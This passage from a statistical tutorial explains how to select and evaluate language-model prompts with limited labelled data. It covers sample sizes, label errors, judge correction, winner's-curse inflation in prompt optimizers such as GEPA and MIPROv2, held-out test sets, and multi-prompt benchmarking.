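Earlier papers had reported that language models could learn a task from a few examples, but researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well they could identify a good prompt using only the few examples.

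They used 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each and nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Five labelled examples had to serve both as worked examples and as the basis for choosing. Their main method was cross-validation:

1. Put four of the examples into the prompt and compute the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth.
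2. Repeat this with each example in turn left out, and average over all 120 orders of the examples.
3. Choose the prompt that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall, measured by the average logarithm.

For the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Across the models, the chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the researchers identified the best prompts by their test accuracy, which tends to overstate how good those prompts are.

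The choice was also risky, because for most of the models the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time and had roughly a 27% chance of losing about 13 points. Perez and colleagues then raised the number of examples in steps from 5 to 40, using models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and found no consistent improvement.

The sample-size formula makes this less surprising. If 20% of items are discordant, five examples contain one discordant item on average. With 40 examples, two prompts have to differ by about 18 points before a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cross-validation on probabilities gets more information from each example than counting right and wrong answers, but evidently not enough. The experiment also used the examples for two purposes at once, so it doesn't show how well 40 labels work when a developer uses them all to compare fixed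 prompts.

Later experiments did reserve them, with newer but still small models. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts each for school mathematics and for MMLU, and scored them on several random subsets of the questions. With 200 questions, two subsets agreed on the best prompt in at most 30% of cases. The full ranking was more stable, with average rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.91. Clearly bad prompts scored badly every time, and most of the changes in rank were among prompts with similar average scores, so choosing the wrong one of those probably made little difference to the score.

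Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a larger validation set helps a prompt optimizer. In one of the tasks, TREC, Qwen3.5-4B classified questions by the kind of answer they call for. MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches among instructions it proposes at the start, raised accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 5.8 points with 16 labelled examples and by 11.4 points with 256. Another optimizer, GEPA, which rewrites instructions after reflecting on failures, gained 18 to 21 points with 16, 64 or 256 examples. The smaller sets left more of GEPA's fixed budget for trying new prompts, which may have made up for the noisier scores.

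Extra labels also have diminishing returns. In *K2P* (2026), going from 20 to 80 questions reduced the average loss from choosing a worse prompt by 2.0 points, but the last 20 of those questions raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The experiment chose prompts by their agreement with a stronger model, so it is indirect evidence about labels.

None of these experiments used the strongest current models. The formula applies to them too, since it depends only on d and Δ, but the differences between prompts may be smaller. In the study by Çelebi and Penczynski, changing the layout of a detailed prompt rarely had a significant effect on recent models. If two such prompts differ by one percentage point in accuracy and are discordant on 5% of items, detecting the difference takes about 3,900 labelled examples, which few developers would find worth the effort.

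### What more labels cannot repair

The intervals rely on the labelled examples being a random sample of the inputs the prompt will be used on. If the shop labels last year's headphone reviews and then starts selling garden furniture, the interval may be wrong for furniture reviews, even if the labelled set is large enough to make it narrow.

The mix of classes in the labelled set can change which template wins, even when each example is realistic. Suppose Template A gets 90% of both positive and negative reviews right, while Template B gets 98% of the positive ones and 70% of the negative ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, A wins by 90% to 84%. If only 5% of real reviews are negative, B wins by 96.6% to 90%. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise balancing the labelled set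 so that rare categories are properly tested. This is sensible, but the shop then has to weight the two classes by their real frequencies before comparing overall accuracy. It may still prefer A if it especially needs to catch complaints.

Labels can also be wrong. On a task with two answers, a wrong label on an item where the templates disagree counts in favour of the wrong template. If 10% of the labels on these items are wrong at random, a true difference of 3 points shrinks to 2.4 on average, and detecting it takes about 1,630 examples instead of 1,040. The error rate is probably higher on these items than elsewhere, since templates are most likely to disagree on borderline inputs. More labels can make up for random errors, but not for errors that favour one template. Such errors can arise if a model drafts the labels using Template A and a person only skims them, or if a developer rechecks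 the labels only where the favoured template lost.

Fang and colleagues recommend reading the cases where the model and the label disagree, because the label may be wrong. They also point out that the level of agreement among expert annotators limits how well a model can be expected to do. In their running example, which scores how specific students' study goals are, agreement among four experts was above 0.85. On a task where people agree much less, a 2-point difference between prompts may depend on who did the labelling.

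Near-duplicates make a set look larger than it is. If every review appears twice, 1,000 labels carry only as much information as 500. Related examples cause a milder version of this problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one model's score was three times as large as the simple formula gave, which made the questions about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

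For groups of m related examples, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation of D within a group. It is zero if knowing which prompt won on one example gives no information about the others in its group. Even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. Kotawala analysed two models that were 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 860 questions in each. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but it raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. A shop whose reviews cluster by product should therefore label a few reviews of many products, rather than many reviews of a few.

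### Correcting a judge with a few labels

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors may favour one prompt. Prediction-powered inference combines its verdicts with a small number of human labels. The judge scores everything, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge is off on average. For each disagreement between two templates on a two-answer task, let J be +1 if the judge prefers A's answer and −1 if it prefers B's, and let D be the value according to the human label. Then

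corrected estimate = average of J on the unlabelled items + average of (D − J) on the labelled items

The earlier judge favoured A's longer explanations, although the two templates were equally accurate. On, say, 1,200 unlabelled disagreements, it picks A 810 times and B 390 times, a lead for A of 35 percentage points. People label another 200 disagreements, chosen at random, and find 100 wins for each template, while the judge picks A for 135 of them and B for 65. The judge therefore overstates A's lead by 35 points on these 200, and subtracting that error from A's lead on the 1,200 gives the right answer, zero. The correction would be less exact with real samples, but its errors would average out over many samples.

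If the two sets of items are separate, the variance of the corrected estimate is

variance of J/N + variance of (D − J)/n

where N is the number of unlabelled items and n the number of labelled ones. A good judge makes D − J zero almost everywhere, so the second term is small. With 200 labels and no judge, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points of the disagreements. The biased judge lowers it only to 6.8. A judge that is right 98% of the time for both templates, as accurate as Claude 4.5 Sonnet was on the Tracking-7 task, lowers it to 3.5. The 200 labels are then worth about 800.

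A poor judge can make the estimate worse than using the labels alone. With a judge that is right 59% of the time, like Llama 3.3 on Geometric, the standard error rises to 9.5 points. Multiplying J by a weight between 0 and 1 in both places avoids this, because a weight near zero makes the estimate rely almost entirely on the labels. The correction also works only if the items to label are chosen at random. If people label only the easy ones, they will underestimate the judge's errors.

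Related methods can check whether a single prompt meets a requirement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on calibrating an imperfect judge so that an evaluator can certify that a system's failure rate is below a set limit.

### When a small set is enough

A developer who only has to pick a prompt needs less evidence than one who wants to show that it is better. Suppose Template A is truly 3 points more accurate than the other template, and only one of the two is right on 12% of items. With 100 labelled reviews, a test would usually find no significant difference, but A would still score higher about 81% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. Choosing the template with the higher score would lose 0.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 1.5 points for choosing at random. If both templates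 cost the same to run, choosing this way may be good enough.

Small sets also work well for detecting large failures. If a new template breaks the output format and gets 12 of 30 reviews right where the old one gets 26, those 30 labels are enough to reject it.

Often any adequate prompt is enough. Fang and colleagues advise deciding in advance how closely a prompt must agree with the labels, given what the results are for, and stopping once a prompt reaches that level. Suppose the shop needs 85% accuracy and Template A gets 95 of 100 fresh reviews right. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 98%, so the search can end there, even if Template B might have scored 96%.

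It takes more data to show that two prompts are practically the same, for instance before replacing a long prompt with a cheaper one. A non-significant difference isn't enough, since a small test rarely finds anything. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem, showing that a compressed model is as accurate as the original to within a margin m. For 80% power, and if the true difference is zero,

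n ≈ 6.18 × d/m²

If the templates disagreed on 12% of reviews (d = 12%) and the margin were 2 points, the shop would need about 1,850 reviews and would have to label about 220 of them. If the templates disagreed on only 2%, it would need about 310 reviews and would have to label about six.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the variance d − Δ² was between 0.03 and 0.2 for most rewritten instructions, and they estimate that confirming a gain of a few points takes a few hundred examples. Reported improvements from a prompt change often rest on fewer. When Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 fresh examples, the estimated gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

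## How choosing the best of many prompts inflates its score

A developer who scores many prompts on one validation set and picks the highest will usually find that the winner does worse on new inputs. Each score depends partly on the prompt's true accuracy and partly on luck, and the highest-scoring prompt has probably had good luck, so its score overstates its accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It may partly explain why the Star Trek prompt's score fell from 66% on the questions used to write it to 52% on others.

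### Ten equally good prompts

Suppose the shop has ten templates, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and 20% of items are discordant between any two of them. It scores all ten on the same 50 reviews. Each measured accuracy is then

score = 80% + luck shared by all ten + the template's own luck

An unusually easy batch of reviews raises all ten templates' scores equally. This shared luck averages out to zero over many batches, and it can't change which template wins. Luck can change the winner only when it raises some templates' scores more than others.

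The size of that luck follows from the discordant items. When two templates are equally accurate, the difference between their scores has a variance of d/n, here 0.2/50. The difference contains the own luck of both templates, so each contributes half of the variance. The standard deviation of one template's own luck is therefore

√(0.2/(2 × 50)) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the centre on average, so the winner's average inflation is

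1.54 × 4.5 ≈ 7 points

The winning template would score about 87%, although it would get only 80% of future reviews right. Choosing it over the other nine does no harm, because all ten are equally good. But the inflated score does cause harm if the shop promises its managers 87% accuracy, or replaces an older template whose true accuracy is 83%.

The table gives the average inflation, in points, for other numbers of equally good prompts, still with 20% discordant items.

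| Validation examples | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

An ordinary confidence interval around the winning prompt's score is centred too high, so it doesn't correct the inflation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated up to 50 equally good candidates on 500 examples. With 50 candidates, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval was above the true accuracy.

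When the prompts differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang give the formula. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and each prompt's own luck has a standard deviation of e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s²/(s² + e²)

Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. If the true accuracies of the shop's ten templates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would score 8.3 points above the average. About 2.6 of those points would reflect higher true accuracy, and 5.7 would be luck. Picking the template with the highest score would still be worthwhile, but the score would overstate its accuracy.

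### Prompts that make the same mistakes

The inflation is smaller when the candidate prompts tend to get the same inputs wrong, because their scores then rise and fall together and differ less by chance. If only 5% of items were discordant between any two of the ten templates, the average inflation would be 3.4 points instead of 7. If the templates made their errors independently and each had 80% accuracy, 32% of items would be discordant and the average inflation would be 8.7 points.

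Minor rewordings of one template usually lead to most of the same errors, so choosing the best of them inflates the score less than choosing the best of several very different prompts. A developer can estimate the inflation from the saved results by counting, for each pair of prompts, the validation examples that the model answers correctly with one prompt but not the other.

### What a prompt optimizer does

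Few people would write a hundred templates by hand, but a prompt optimizer can easily produce that many by repeatedly proposing, scoring and selecting prompts.

In the simplest loop that Hu and Tang tested, a language model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples where that instruction produced a wrong answer. The model then writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores them on the validation set and replaces the current instruction with the best of the four if that one scores higher. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds.

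GEPA keeps a whole pool of prompts. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, describe its loop as follows:

1. Pick a parent prompt from those that do best on at least some of the validation examples, even if their average is lower.
2. Run the parent on a small batch of training examples.
3. Have a language model read the inputs, reasoning, answers and feedback, and write a revised prompt.
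4. Score the revision on the same small batch. If it improves on the parent, score it on the full validation set and add it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

In one run, GEPA started from a one-line instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the final answer in a box. Its first revision required the model to write only the boxed answer, with exact values preferred to decimals. A second revision added a rule for multiple-choice answers. The validation score, which also counted correct formatting and completed calls, rose from 85.9 to 86.8 and then to 91.9. Exact-match accuracy on 250 unseen problems from MATH-500 rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, so the improvement was real, though some of it came from writing answers in the form that the scoring program expected.

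MIPROv2 chooses among its initial instructions by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate to test. Hu and Tang gave it 16 instructions and 24 trials. Like GEPA, MIPROv2 selects its final prompt by validation score, so that score is subject to the winner's curse.

### Reusing the same examples

Most optimizers score every round on the same validation set. Ten rounds of ten candidates are roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 100 prompts, which the table lists as inflating the score by 11 points, compared with 7 for a single round. This is only a rough guide, because later candidates are derived from earlier winners. The inflation can be larger if the optimizer uses errors on the validation examples to write rules that suit only those examples.

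A current prompt with a lucky score is also hard to beat, so the loop may reject new prompts that are slightly better. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. When their loops used 16 validation examples, changes accepted in the first round looked 9.1 points better than they were. Later changes, which had to beat an instruction that had already won on the same examples, looked only 5.2 points better.

The total inflation kept growing anyway. With 16 examples, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 over rounds 11 to 20. With 256 examples, it averaged 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7 points over the same periods. These figures leave out any luck in the starting instruction's own score.

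Drawing new examples for every round would stop a lucky score from carrying over, but it uses up labels quickly and may not lead to a better prompt. Hu and Tang tried it in one setting with three runs. The loop accepted twice as many changes as it did when it reused the same examples, but its final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The experiment was too small to settle which method works better.

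### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang's main experiment measured how much a loop's final score differs from its accuracy on unseen examples. They wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run. Two versions of Qwen2.5 rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: TREC, GSM8K and Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Hu and Tang ran each combination eight times and measured true accuracy on 600 unseen examples. The examples of errors shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the validation set affected only the scoring.

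| Model and task | Inflation, 16 examples | Inflation, 256 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final validation score exceeded accuracy on unseen examples by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant on every task except Banking77, where it narrowly missed the threshold. On that task, the loops with 16 examples raised their validation scores by 12.5 points while their accuracy on unseen examples fell slightly.

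The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and a one-sentence starting instruction leaves plenty of room for improvement. Hu and Tang therefore also tested GEPA and MIPROv2 with newer models, using Qwen3.5-4B to do the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B to write the prompts. The reported gain is how much the validation score rose from the starting prompt to the final one. GEPA's results are from runs limited to 1,000 scored answers.

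| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Reported gain, 256 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 examples, GEPA's validation scores showed twice the real gain on TREC, and a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was almost zero. Part of the error on TREC came from the final prompt's inflated score, and part came from the starting prompt, which happened to score about 5 points below its true accuracy on those small sets.

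These results concern the validation scores that a developer sees when running GEPA. They don't cast doubt on the gains in GEPA's own paper, which come from separate test sets.

The inflation was just as bad when the starting prompt was already good, which is probably more common in practice. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt. With 16 examples, the reported gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 examples, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

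The winner's curse formula predicted how the overstatement would vary with the size of the validation set and the number of candidates. But where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. Hu and Tang point out that the candidates in GEPA's pool had already been selected using the validation set, which the formula doesn't account for.

### More examples and stricter rules

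A larger validation set reliably reduces score inflation, but it doesn't always lead to a better prompt. On TREC, real gains grew with validation set size in the simple loops and in all five pairs of MIPROv2 runs, but there was no detectable increase with GEPA.

With a budget of 2,250 scored answers, GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts when the validation set had 16 examples, but only 9 when it had 256. For GEPA, scoring many prompts inaccurately worked about as well as scoring a few accurately. MIPROv2 compared much the same instructions with either set, so it clearly benefited from the larger set's more accurate scores.

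Another idea is to make the optimizer harder to convince. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule, which accepts any improvement, with three stricter ones:

- McNemar's test at the 5% level
- choosing the best candidate on half of the validation set and accepting it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half
- a Bayesian rule that uses earlier runs to estimate how often rewrites help, and accepts a change only if its expected true gain is positive

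Two results gave good reason to expect these rules to help. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new instructions were better than the one they would replace. In single decisions on fresh sets of 16 examples, the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better than the simple rule, mainly because it accepted far fewer changes.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused a validation set. With 16 examples, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, although neither difference was statistically clear. McNemar's test lowered the score on TREC by 7 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. To accept a change, the one-sided test needs at least five examples that only one of the two prompts gets right, and if there are exactly five, all must favour the change. A set of 16 examples rarely meets that requirement.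 Across 16 runs on TREC, McNemar's test accepted three changes, whereas the simple rule accepted 41.

Lock-in may explain why stricter rules add so little, since a new prompt already has to beat the current prompt's lucky score. Hu and Tang did not test this directly. A developer with few examples may reasonably accept some bad changes in order to find the good ones, as long as the final score comes from data that wasn't used to choose the prompt.

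### An untouched test set

The simplest way to get an unbiased score is to evaluate the chosen prompt on a test set of examples that nobody used to choose it. Luck on those examples can't have affected the choice, so the score isn't inflated on average.

Hu and Tang found that the gains the loops measured on 16 validation examples were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unseen examples cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra model calls, a tenth of the loop's budget for scoring candidates.

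The bigger drawback is needing 64 extra labels. Adding them to the validation set might have led to a better prompt, but it would have done less to make the reported score accurate. Loops with 64 validation examples still had a typical error of 9.0 points.

A very small test set can also be inaccurate. With 256 validation examples, the loops' reported scores were typically off by 4.7 points, while scores from a test on 64 unseen examples were typically off by 6.7. The small test was right on average, but its scores varied more. A developer with a large validation set therefore needs a fairly large test set as well.

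Developers with no labels to spare can instead use the formula for the real share of the winner's lead to shrink the reported gain. In the loops with 16 examples, this cut the average bias to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The correction was too large on TREC and too small on the other tasks, because the formula doesn't account for luck shared by all the candidates in a round.

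### Repeated splits

A single test set uses each label for only one purpose. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN that uses the same examples for both choosing and scoring, but never in the same split:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of prompts.
2. Run every prompt on the shortlist on a pool of labelled examples that the search did not use.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Compute each prompt's accuracy s on the first half and convert it into a weight:

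   weight of prompt k = exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

4. Multiply each prompt's accuracy on the second half by its weight, and add up the results.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the ten totals.
6. To get a confidence interval, randomly reweight the examples' contributions 2,000 times and see how much the result varies. This calculation includes the effect of each example on the weights.

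Because the weights vary smoothly with the scores, one changed answer can't switch the whole result from one prompt to another. In a simulation with nearly tied prompts, intervals based on picking the single best prompt contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. Intervals based on smooth weights contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

The quantity SIREN estimates depends on the setting τ. Zhang and colleagues use τ = 1 in their main experiments, which makes the weights almost equal. If one prompt on a shortlist is 90% accurate and the other nine are 80% accurate, the best one gets a weight of only 11%, and the estimate is about 81%. That is close to the shortlist's average and would be too low for a developer who plans to use the best prompt. A smaller τ gives the best prompt more weight.

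Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using the accuracy of SIREN's own weighted mix of prompts as the reference. The highest score on the shortlist was 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference on average, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. Part of that gap arose because the best prompt was better than the mix. When they instead compared each method's estimate with the accuracy its own rule would deliver, the highest score was off by 0.22 points and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. This second comparison used questions from the same pool, so it doesn't measure how far off either estimate would be on new questions.

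SIREN is most useful for judging a whole tuning procedure, such as when comparing two models that have each been through the same search. It requires running the entire shortlist on the pool, but without repeating the search. Nested cross-validation, the standard method for models that learn from their training data, required 20 complete searches in one comparison. Fang and colleagues argue that it is less useful for prompts, because a fixed prompt gives the same answers whichever part of the data it runs on.

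### How large a gain could be luck?

Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain that luck alone would produce if none of the candidates were better than the starting prompt. For k candidates and n validation examples, their approximation is

σ/√n × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. They also simulated it. They took the observed differences, shifted them so that they averaged zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of k results. Repeating this 20,000 times showed what gains to expect from luck.

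They applied both methods to four runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two runs used GEPA and two used SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions and keeps only edits that raise the validation score. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages. The figures are in points.

| Run | Formula | Simulation, median | Simulation, 95th percentile | Validation gain | Gain on unseen examples |
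|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the gain above the 95th percentile carried over to unseen examples. The formula gives higher values than the simulated medians partly because √(2 ln k) is too large for few candidates. Hu and Tang note that √(2 ln k) gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of the correct 1.03.

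The harmful SkillOpt edit on HotpotQA added an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers. The answers became longer, which the scoring rule penalized. The optimizer accepted the edit because it improved the score by 0.8 points on 100 validation examples.

A gain above the threshold doesn't guarantee a better score on new questions. When the same researchers ran SkillOpt on HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B, the validation score rose by 15.6 points, but the score on 500 unseen questions fell by 3.2. They did not compute a threshold for that run, but 15.6 is well above the 9.1-point threshold from the DeepSeek run, although the noise may have differed. They describe the formula as a diagnostic, "not a validated acceptance threshold". It needs no extra labels and can help a developer recognise when a small gain means little, but it can't replace a test set.

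### Cheaper searches

Bandit methods reduce the number of model calls by giving promising prompts more of the budget. FormatSpread does this with Thompson sampling. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another bandit method, TRIPLE, which treats choosing a prompt as a search for the best slot machine under a fixed budget and uses techniques such as successive halving.

Suppose the shop has 16 templates and 200 validation reviews. Testing every template on every review takes 3,200 calls. With successive halving, the shop could run all 16 on 25 reviews, the best eight on 25 more, the best four on another 50, and the best two on the last 100. That takes 1,000 calls, but it could eliminate the best template if that template happens to score badly on the early reviews.

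The winner's score is still biased. The winner survived each round partly because it did well on that round's reviews, and its final average includes the reviews from every round. The final 100 reviews don't give an unbiased score either, because the method used them to choose between the last two templates. The calls that the method saves can be used to run the winner on new reviews, but someone still has to label those reviews.

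ESPO, the optimizer that Liu and colleagues propose, tries to reduce the effect of luck by resampling. It typically chooses among about ten candidates using only 30 validation examples. It draws 20 random samples of 30 from these examples, with repeats allowed, and picks the prompt that scores best in the most samples. Liu and colleagues report that generating more varied candidates without this step lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Resampling may therefore improve the choice, but it adds no information about inputs outside the original 30. A prompt that scored well on those 30 by luck will tend to score well on the resamples too, so Liu and colleagues report the chosen prompt's accuracy on 500 separate examples.

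### Dividing 400 labelled examples

A developer who only wants to pick a prompt, and doesn't need to know how accurate it is, can use every label for choosing. Anyone who has to report an accuracy, or show that a new prompt beats the old one, needs to hold some back. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10% to 20% of the labels to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose among them, and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 400 labelled reviews, the shop could proceed as follows:

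1. Shuffle the reviews and divide them into sets of 60, 220 and 120. Keep near-duplicates, and ideally all reviews of one product, in the same set. Put the 120 away.

2. Use the 60 to write and improve templates. Read the errors, add rules, and try as many versions as seem useful. If an optimizer needs examples of errors, take them from this set.

3. Settle on a short list of about ten templates that includes the one already in use. Run them all on the 220 reviews and choose the one with the highest score, or a cheaper one that scores nearly as well. Don't edit any template after seeing these scores. An optimizer can use the 220 as its validation set, but its best score will then be the product of many more comparisons.

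4. Run the chosen template and the current one on the 120 reviews, once. Report these results and their confidence intervals, not the score from step 3.

If all ten templates are equally good, and any two of them differ in whether they are right on 12% of reviews, the winner's score on the 220 reviews will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A winner that scores 90% on those reviews might get 104 of the last 120 right, or 87%, with a Wilson interval from 79% to 92%. If that interval is too wide, the shop can move reviews from the middle set to the last one. A split of 60, 140 and 200 would narrow the interval to about ±5 points, but would make it harder to find the best template.

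If the result on the 120 reviews is disappointing, the shop can change the template and test it again, but it will need newly labelled reviews to get an unbiased score.

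## Depending less on any single prompt

Accuracy measured with one prompt depends on that prompt as well as the model. Evaluators can test many prompts and report how the scores vary. Developers can also change the system so that its answers depend less on the prompt's wording.

### Scores over many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, collecting about 6.5 million answers. On two of their three benchmarks, each task had roughly 175 to 240 versions of the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated them, and annotators removed the 10% to 16% that were faulty. For the third benchmark, the researchers used 7 to 12 human-written versions per task.

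They propose separate measures for different users:

average performance = mean accuracy over all templates

maximum performance = accuracy with the best template

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a task that asks which of two words rhymes with a third, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest maximum score of the 16 open models, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%. Because of the 57-point gap between its maximum and average, Falcon's combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32, while a model that scored 60% with every template would get 0.60. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by average or maximum performance.

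Guessing between two words would give 50%, so an average of 17% probably means that with many templates the models gave no answer that the scoring program recognised. A low average can therefore have the same cause as the scoring failures Hua and colleagues found.

Leaving the faulty instructions in the pool barely changed how the models ranked on these measures. An evaluator who only wants a ranking can probably skip the manual check.

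Estimating the average also takes little compute. For four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random template for each question instead of running every template on every question. One pass needs no more model calls than an ordinary single-prompt test, and its expected score equals the average over all the templates. They repeated it 20 times to reduce the noise. This method doesn't show how much scores differ between templates, which requires a separate estimate for each one.

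### Estimating the whole distribution

Running 100 templates on the 14,000 or so questions in MMLU takes 1.4 million calls. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the distribution of the 100 scores from about 2% of those calls. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who answered different questions:

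P(template i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the quality of template i and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. PromptEval runs each template on a small sample of questions, chosen so that every template and every question gets about the same number of runs. It then fits all the θ and β values by logistic regression. A question that most templates get wrong gets a high β, so getting it wrong lowers a template's θ only slightly.

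Suppose the shop has 100 reviews, half of them easy and half hard, and tries each template on only 20. By chance, Template A gets 15 easy reviews and Template B gets 5.

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews tried | 15 easy, 5 hard | 5 easy, 15 hard |
| Correct | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Predicted correct on the other 80 | 53.3 | 57.1 |
| Estimated accuracy on all 100 | 69.3% | 69.1% |

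The predictions assume that the fitted model gives both templates θ = 0, easy reviews β = −2 and hard ones β = 0, which means an 88% chance of success on an easy review and 50% on a hard one. The estimate adds the predicted successes on the untried reviews to the observed successes, and the 20-point gap almost disappears. In practice, the program infers which reviews are hard from how the other templates did on them.

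PromptEval can also estimate θ from features of the template's text, which lets it use results for one template to estimate θ for similar ones. The versions that did this were the most accurate in Maia Polo and colleagues' tests.

The output is a set of quantiles. The 50% quantile, or median, is the score of a typical template. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced one might get. They could usually estimate the median well from 200 calls per task, but the extreme quantiles needed more.

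The basic model assumes, often wrongly, that a better template improves the odds of success on every question by the same factor. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), compared the gap between the best and worst templates on individual examples with the gap over whole datasets. On average, a fixed ranking of templates left 54% of the variation on individual examples unexplained, because different templates were best for different examples. PromptEval's estimate of a template's overall accuracy can still be good, since such errors partly cancel out, but its predictions for single questions are less reliable.

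Testing many prompts is more worthwhile when the final score combines few tasks. Across all of MMLU, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best of 15 open models under every template, but within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was about 10 points for most models. Testing many prompts also works for the grading prompts of an LLM judge. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 versions of its instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them.

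### Mean, worst or best

The right summary depends on who will write the prompts and what the result is for.

| Question | Summary to report | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How well will the model work for people who write their own prompts? | Mean or median over prompts | The tested prompts may not resemble what users write |
| How badly could an unlucky wording hurt? | Low quantile or minimum | The lowest score is partly bad luck |
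| What is the model able to do? | Maximum, measured again on new inputs | An untested prompt might do better |
| How accurate is the template in this product? | That template's own accuracy | The score is inflated if the same labels were used to choose it |

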